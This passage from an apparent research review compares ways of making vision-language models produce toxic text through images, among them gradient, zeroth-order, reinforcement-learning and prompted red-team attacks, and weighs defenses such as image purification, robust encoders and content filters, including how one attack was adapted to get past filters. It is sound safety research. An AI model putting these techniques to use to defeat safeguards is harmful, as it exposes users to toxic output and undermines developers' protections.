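| Limit on pixel change | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6% | 37.5% |
| 32/255 | 59.4% | 32.7% |
| 64/255 | 67.2% | 37.1% |
| No limit | 66.0% | 32.8% |

These pictures were all optimized without cleaning in place. Qi and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about DiffPure and adapts to it, and they warn that the defense might fail against one. The figures therefore show only that cleaning stops existing pictures, such as one that circulates online. Cleaning also offers no protection when attackers run an open model themselves, since they can skip that step.

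Bailey and colleagues tried two simpler defenses, adding random noise and compressing the picture as a JPEG file. Pictures with looser limits on pixel changes withstood noise better, and patches optimized to work anywhere in the picture withstood high levels of both noise and compression. The attackers had not prepared for either defense, so an adaptive attack would probably do at least as well. If such patches work because they contain recognizable shapes, cleaning may also work less well against UltraBreak, whose optimization favors the same kind of features.

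### Image encoders trained to resist small changes

Another defense is to retrain the image encoder so that small changes to a picture barely affect its output. *Robust CLIP* (2024) does this for CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA, with a method called FARE. Training tries to minimize

max over δ of |f_new(x + δ) − f_original(x)|²

where x is an ordinary picture, δ is a change within the pixel limit, and f is an encoder's output. An attacker inside the training loop looks for the change that disturbs the new encoder's output most. The encoder then learns to give nearly the same output as the original encoder gives for the unchanged picture. Because the outputs stay close to the original ones, the new encoder can take the old one's place in LLaVA.

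An earlier method, TeCoA, uses the labels of a standard image dataset to train the encoder to keep classifying altered pictures correctly. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), this makes the encoder overfit to those labels, and FARE avoids the problem by training without labels or text.

This defense faces a stronger attacker than the cleaning methods did. The attacker in the training loop adapts to every new version of the encoder. *Robust CLIP* then measures LLaVA's performance under attack with each encoder installed. In its main example, LLaVA with an encoder trained with a limit of 4/255 resisted the attack and still described the picture well.

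The main weakness of *Robust CLIP* is that it trained its encoders only against pixel changes of up to 2/255 or 4/255. In Bailey's tests on an undefended LLaVA, attacks failed at 2/255 and mostly succeeded at 4/255, so the stronger encoder covers the range where attacks begin to work. But Qi's pictures changed by at least four times as much, and a user trying to misuse a model can change a picture by any amount. Training for larger changes is difficult even on much simpler tasks. Bailey and colleagues cite a standard test in which a classifier sorts small pictures into ten categories while an attacker changes each pixel by up to 8/255. The best accuracy on it rose only from 65.9% in October 2020 to 70.7% in August 2023.

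## Reinforcement learning and gradient attacks compared

Neither RedDiffuser's published results nor STARE's include an image optimized with the target model's gradients. Mao and colleagues' white-box baseline has white-box access only to the image generator. Both teams could have run a gradient attack, because they trained against versions of LLaVA, whose weights are public. No later study seems to have compared the two approaches on toxic continuation, so any comparison has to rely on separate experiments.

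### A rough comparison of strength

Raw gains in toxicity rate are hard to compare across studies. On RedDiffuser's held-out prefixes, 76% of outputs were already toxic with an ordinary picture, which left little room for a rise. The table therefore divides each gain by the share of outputs that were harmless with an ordinary picture. For MiniGPT-4, this is (67.2 − 34.8) / (100 − 34.8), or 50%. All the rates come from Perspective API, in percent:

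| Attack | Target model | Ordinary picture | Optimized picture | Gain as a share of harmless outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | MiniGPT-4 | 34.8 | 67.2 | 50 |
| Gradient | InstructBLIP | 34.2 | 61.3 | 41 |
| Gradient | LLaVA on Llama 2 Chat | 9.2 | 52.3 | 47 |
| RedDiffuser, held-out prefixes | LLaVA-1.5 | 75.6 | 79.3 | 15 |
| STARE without the prompt editor | LLaVA-1.6 | 8.4 | 20.3 | 13 |

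The gradient results come from Qi and colleagues. Their figures and RedDiffuser's are each the best of four versions of the attack.

The gap is wide, but some of it comes from differences in test conditions. Qi and colleagues' ordinary picture was a photograph of a panda, unrelated to the prefixes. RedDiffuser's ordinary pictures showed the subject of each prefix, so they had already provoked some toxic text before training. Measured from a text-only baseline, RedDiffuser's figure would be 31%. STARE's prefixes were also milder, which may make their continuations harder to turn toxic. Even so, a gradient attack probably has a stronger effect on the model it was optimized against, as expected given the attacker's greater access.

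### Why one reward is a noisier guide than a gradient

Suppose a picture has only two pixels. Brightening the first by one step raises the expected toxicity score by 0.03, and brightening the second by the same amount raises it by 0.01. An attacker with white-box access can calculate both derivatives directly.

An attacker who receives only a score has to change the picture and see how the score changes. If the attacker brightens the first pixel and darkens the second, and the score rises by 0.02, the attacker can't tell how much each pixel contributed. Crediting the whole rise to each change gives estimates of 0.02 for brightening the first pixel and −0.02 for brightening the second, and the second estimate has the wrong sign. If the attacker then brightens both pixels, the score rises by 0.04, and both estimates are 0.04. The averages over the two trials are 0.03 and 0.01, which are the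 correct values.

The same method works for any number of pixels, but the errors grow. Let g_i be the true derivative for color value i, and let z_i be +1 or −1, depending on whether the attacker raised or lowered that value. One trial gives the estimate

estimate for i = g_i + Σ_{j≠i} g_j z_i z_j

The sum contains the effects of all the other changes, with random signs. If the picture has d color values and every derivative has the same size g, the typical error after n trials is

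g × √((d − 1) / n)

A 224 by 224 pixel picture has 150,528 color values, so one trial estimates a derivative with an error about 388 times as large as the derivative. The attacker would need about 150,000 trials to reduce the error to the size of the derivative, about as many as changing the values one at a time would take. A gradient attack gets all 150,528 derivatives from one forward and one backward pass through the model.

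A trained image generator avoids part of this problem because it doesn't adjust pixels separately. Reinforcement learning compares whole pictures that may differ in mood, style or added objects, which can change the reward much more than a tiny adjustment to one pixel. The generator can also draw recognizable things from the start, so it wastes few trials on meaningless patterns. But the reward still can't be traced to particular denoising steps.

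Gradient attacks also have a weakness, because they precisely optimize a substitute goal. In Qi and colleagues' attack, that goal is to make 66 chosen sentences more probable. RedDiffuser's rewards are noisy, but they are based on continuations that the target model generated.

### Estimating derivatives from queries

Zeroth-order methods use the trial-and-error estimate from the two-pixel example to attack a model without access to its weights. They need only queries, like RedDiffuser and STARE, but they can change pixels freely, like a gradient attack. A common version tests a small change in both directions:

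estimated gradient = z × [s(x + ηz) − s(x − ηz)] / (2η)

Here x is the picture, z is a random direction, η is the size of the change, and s is the score the attacker wants to raise. Averaging over many directions makes the estimate more accurate.

*Zer0-Jack* (Chen, 2024) applies this idea to VLMs and optimizes one patch of the picture at a time. By the formula for the typical error, a 32 by 32 pixel patch, with 3,072 color values, would reduce the error of one trial from 388 times the derivative to about 55 times. The attacker would then have to work through 49 patches, which offsets some of this gain. Chen reports a 98.2% success rate against MiniGPT-4 and also reports direct attacks on commercial models such as GPT-4o. These tests measured whether the model obeyed harmful requests, so they don't show how well the method would raise the toxicity of continuations.

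The number of queries the method needs depends on what the target model returns. If the model's interface gives token probabilities, the attacker can score a picture by the probability of a chosen text, which changes smoothly with the picture. If it returns only text, the attacker has to detect a tiny change in average toxicity among continuations that vary at random. For example, if a small change to the picture raises average toxicity by 0.001 and the scores of single continuations have a standard deviation of 0.3, the attacker would need 180,000 continuations of each version of the picture to make the standard error of the difference as small as the effect. Larger changes to the picture are easier to detect, but they give a cruder estimate of the gradient.

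STARE's tests include a zeroth-order attack, DiffZOO, but it edits the words of the prompt. For each word, it adjusts one number that controls whether to replace it and 20 that control the choice of replacement. A 12-word prefix therefore has 252 numbers to adjust, and Mao and colleagues ran only three rounds of updates. DiffZOO's modest toxicity rate is weak evidence of what a zeroth-order attack on pixels could do with a larger budget.

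### What the attacks cost

Wang and Ma trained RedDiffuser's generator on six GPUs, with 24 pictures per GPU in each batch, for 600 updates. If every update used new pictures, the training needed

6 × 24 × 600 = 86,400 pictures

At two queries per picture, 86,400 pictures require 172,800 queries to the target model. Both numbers are probably upper limits, since RedDiffuser can reuse a batch, and two updates per batch would halve them. The search for image prompts adds only a few hundred queries for the 132 training prefixes.

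At 32 queries per prefix, a single pass through STARE's 10,000 training prefixes would take 320,000 queries.

Qi and colleagues ran 5,000 gradient steps with eight sentences in each batch, so their optimization needed 40,000 forward and 40,000 backward passes. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to about 120,000 forward passes.

| | Gradient attack | RedDiffuser |
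|---|---|---|
| Pictures made in the optimization | 1, updated 5,000 times | Up to 86,400 |
| Use of the target model | 40,000 forward and 40,000 backward passes | Up to 172,800 written answers |
| Feedback to the attacker | About 750 million derivatives | Up to 86,400 rewards |
| Work for each new prefix | None | A search for an image prompt, then a new picture |

The totals in the second row look similar, but RedDiffuser's queries take longer. In a gradient attack, the target model processes a known sentence in one pass. To answer a RedDiffuser query, it has to generate one token at a time, so a 30-token answer takes 30 sequential steps. RedDiffuser also has to generate each image in many denoising steps and calculate gradients through the image generator. The gradient attack needs more memory per sentence, because the backward pass uses intermediate results from the whole target model.

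The gradient attack also takes less work to reuse. Qi and colleagues used a single picture for 1,225 new prefixes. RedDiffuser's generator works on new prefixes too, but it has to make a new picture for each one. Unlike a universal picture, each of these can fit its text.

For a developer with access to the weights, a gradient attack is the more efficient way to find out whether images can push a model toward toxic text. This advantage disappears when the attacker has only black-box access, because the attacker cannot compute the model's gradients.

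### Which attack is more realistic

Papers that propose black-box attacks often make three criticisms of gradient attacks, each only partly right: that they are impractical, are easy to detect and transfer poorly to other models. *IDEATOR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes versions of all three.

A direct gradient attack requires white-box access, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. Developers testing their own models and people misusing a model that anyone can download already have this access.

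Wang and colleagues write that adversarial images often lack meaning, which makes them easy for safety mechanisms to detect, but they don't test this. Their description fits images that start from random noise and have no limit on pixel changes. It fits Qi and colleagues' most tightly limited image much less well, because that one still looks like a panda. An ordinary-looking image may still fail against a prepared defender, because software might detect altered pixels that a person would miss, and cleaning the image can remove the adversarial pattern.

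A trained generator's pictures face a different obstacle, because filters can block them for their content. Wang and Ma placed two filters in front of LLaVA: Stable Diffusion's safety checker and a VLM that looks for sexual, violent or otherwise unsafe content. The filters blocked 46% of RedDiffuser's pictures, nearly as many as they blocked from the ordinary generator. Blocked pictures produced no text and so counted as harmless. With the filters in place, RedDiffuser's usual training raised the toxicity rate by less than one percentage point, or about ten more toxic outputs among 1,199.

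RedDiffuser got past the filters only after Wang and Ma adapted it to them. They set the toxicity reward to zero for blocked pictures. They also replaced many of the image prompts, having the language model write a new one whenever the filters blocked all ten pictures generated from a prompt. The adapted attack's large gain could come from the new prompts, the new training or both, because the experiment did not test the new prompts with the ordinary generator. A faintly altered panda picture would presumably pass filters of this kind, though that is also untested.

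Wang and Ma argue that plausible pictures make an audit more realistic, and their pictures do resemble things a user might upload. However, their evidence is CLIPScore, which measures whether a picture matches its image prompt. They did not ask people whether the pictures looked natural or were likely to accompany such text. STARE's published examples include pictures of fire, weapons and bloodied bodies, which are hardly typical of everyday use.

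The criticism that gradient attacks transfer poorly has the most support. Images made with gradient attacks mostly failed on unrelated models in the larger studies, while generated images raised toxicity rates in commercial models that STARE had not trained against. But no study has tested both kinds of image on the same unseen models with the same prefixes. Wang and colleagues left gradient attacks out of their transfer tests because they considered the poor transfer already established.

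### The variety of failures found

A gradient attack tends to elicit the kind of text in its target sentences. In Qi and colleagues' tests, for example, identity attacks rose far more than sexually explicit outputs. A developer could look for other failures by choosing other sentences, but would have to run a new optimization for each set.

RedDiffuser and STARE optimize for a toxicity classifier's scores, so they mostly find outputs that the classifier scores highly and the target model readily writes. In STARE's main test, the share of obscene outputs rose from 10.63% with ordinary pictures to 29.73%, while identity attacks rose from 3.97% to 6.14%. Neither study counts how many distinct failures its attacker found. The generator could be using the same few visual tricks throughout, a form of mode collapse that toxicity rates cannot reveal. The results may still look varied because each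 prefix has its own picture.

Generated pictures have one clear advantage, which is that a developer can see what they show. If caricatures of overweight people lead to insults, the developer can investigate that specific weakness and collect similar pictures for safety training. A pattern of altered pixels shows that the model can fail, but gives little indication of what kind of everyday picture would make it fail.

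### What training adds to a prompted attacker

An attacker doesn't have to be trained. IDEATOR instructs an existing VLM to act as a red team. The VLM generates a text prompt and an image prompt, then revises its attempt based on the target model's answer.

Wang and colleagues compared IDEATOR with gradient attacks on 100 harmful requests to MiniGPT-4 and checked the answers by hand:

| Attack | Success rate |
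|---|---|
| No attack | 35% |
| Gradient attack on the picture (Qi and colleagues' method) | 68% |
| Gradient attack on picture and text | 94% |
| IDEATOR, one try | 45% |
| IDEATOR, up to 21 tries | 94% |

IDEATOR's 94% is the share of requests for which at least one of up to 21 tries worked, while the gradient attacks used one precomputed input for all the requests. With one try, IDEATOR did worse than the gradient-optimized image. Repeating the plain request 21 times would probably also have raised the 35%. The comparison shows that a prompted attacker can find failures without training or access to the weights, but not that its individual attempts are as strong as a gradient attack.

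The results also suggest that starting over helps about as much as revising an attempt using feedback. Three independent tries succeeded on 64% of the requests, and three successive revisions of one attempt succeeded on 68%, a difference of four requests. Seven independent tries succeeded on 85%, compared with 80% for nine tries arranged as three attempts with three rounds each. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning should therefore have to outperform independent tries that use the same number of queries. Neither RedDiffuser nor STARE tested this.

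*TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) organizes a prompted attacker's search as a tree of strategies, with broad ideas as branches and specific methods as leaves. In each round, a language model either refines a promising method or adds a new one. A second model then carries out the method using 11 tools for tasks such as rotating, combining and generating images. With Llama Guard 3 as the judge, the system succeeded on 87.6% of 500 harmful questions against GPT-4o and 61.6% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since overtaken by newer models.

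The tree seems to help. When Li and colleagues replaced it with an unstructured list of strategies, success against GPT-4o fell to 71.8% and the strategies became less varied. A set of 15 strategies from the system was also slightly more varied in meaning than a set combined from 15 earlier methods. This measures the variety of the attacks, but different attacks can expose the same weakness.

A prompted attacker can improve without retraining whenever a better model becomes available, while a trained generator would have to go through reinforcement learning again. Switching to Gemini-2.5-Pro to carry out the attack strategies raised the success rate against a large Qwen3-VL model from 76.4% to 89.8%.

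Li and colleagues also list a trained attacker, Arondight, which succeeded 58.36% of the time against Qwen-VL, compared with 99.00% for TreeTeaming. They copied Arondight's figure from its own paper because its code is not public, so the two results may be based on different questions, judges and numbers of tries. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that prompting works better than training.

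#### Handwritten prompts and existing memes

Erol, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, come closer to the continuation task, but do not optimize the images. They took memes from two collections, one of hateful memes and one about US politics, and used CLIP to match each with the most similar prefix from RealToxicityPrompts. They then asked five open VLMs to complete the text. Perspective API rated between 8.7% and 21.5% of the continuations as toxic, depending on the model. Across the five models, this simple request elicited more toxicity than three more elaborate handwritten prompts, which asked the model to explain a joke, play an extremist or ignore its rules.

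One of the five models Erol and colleagues tested was LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, which STARE also targeted. With existing memes, 14.7% of its continuations were toxic. In STARE's tests, Perspective API flagged 8.4% of the model's outputs with ordinary generated pictures and 20.3% with pictures from the trained generator. The rate for existing memes falls between these two, even though it counts only the general toxicity label and STARE's rates count any label.

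The matching makes this comparison uncertain. Prefixes that resemble hateful or political memes are probably more toxic than a random sample, and Erol and colleagues did not test them without a picture or with a neutral one, so the text could account for most of the 14.7%. But memes are realistic, since people made and shared them, and they take almost no effort to test. Any comparison meant to show what training adds should include them.

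There is little direct evidence on whether training an attacker works better than prompting one. In RedDiffuser's held-out test, training added 1.88 points to the result of a short prompt search, but it used up to 655 pictures per training prefix, while the search probably tried about three. In STARE's test, retraining the generator with DDPO produced a toxicity rate 9.22 points higher than that of ART, a prompted attacker, but ART never received the toxicity scores. Nobody has given a prompted attacker the same scores and the same number of queries as a trained one.

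### A fair test

The two kinds of attack differ in both the feedback they use and the pictures they can make. Comparing a gradient attack on pixels with a trained generator changes both at once. Four conditions would separate the effects:

| | Gradients of the target model | Scores from queries |
|---|---|---|
| Any pixels | Gradient attack | Zeroth-order attack |
| Pictures from an image generator | Gradients passed back into the generator | Reinforcement learning |

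If both attacks in the bottom row transferred to other models and neither in the top row did, the likely reason would be the use of natural pictures. If the attacks in the left column were stronger on the original target and those in the right column transferred better, the feedback would be the more likely cause.

The target should be an open model, so that every attack can run on it, with several unrelated models held back to test transfer. All the attackers should train on the same prefixes and be tested on the same new ones. RedDiffuser searches again for each new prefix, while Qi and colleagues used one fixed picture, so a fair test would run each attack both with and without a new search per prefix. The gradient attack should aim for toxic continuations of the training prefixes rather than 66 unrelated sentences, which are a poor substitute for that goal.

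Several simpler conditions would show how much of the effect comes from optimization:

- the text alone
- the text with a blank picture
- the text with an ordinary generated picture of its subject
- the text with the best of many ordinary pictures, chosen with as many queries as the trained attacker used
- the text with a picture from a prompted attacker that receives the same scores

The fourth condition matters because a method can seem effective just because it tried many pictures. If every picture gives a toxic continuation 20% of the time, trying ten pictures has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of producing at least one toxic continuation, even though no picture is better than the others. The researchers should therefore choose the pictures using one set of continuations and calculate the toxicity rate from a new set.

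The comparison should report both target queries, which matter to an outsider who pays for access or risks being blocked, and total computation, which matters to a developer who owns the model. Results at several budgets would show whether training saves queries or computation only when the attack covers many prefixes. The final scores should cover only the new words and come from a classifier that no attacker trained on, and people should rate a sample of the continuations. With 1,000 test prefixes and toxicity rates near 25%, the difference between two attacks has a standard error of about 1.9 points if each prefix gets one continuation and the samples are independent. That is too imprecise to detect an effect as small as that of RedDiffuser's training, so the researchers would need more continuations or a paired comparison.

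The researchers should also count distinct failures, pass every picture through the same content filter and cleaning step, and give each attacker time to adapt to these defenses. A developer may reasonably prefer an attack with a lower toxicity rate if it finds many kinds of failure that get past the defenses already in place.
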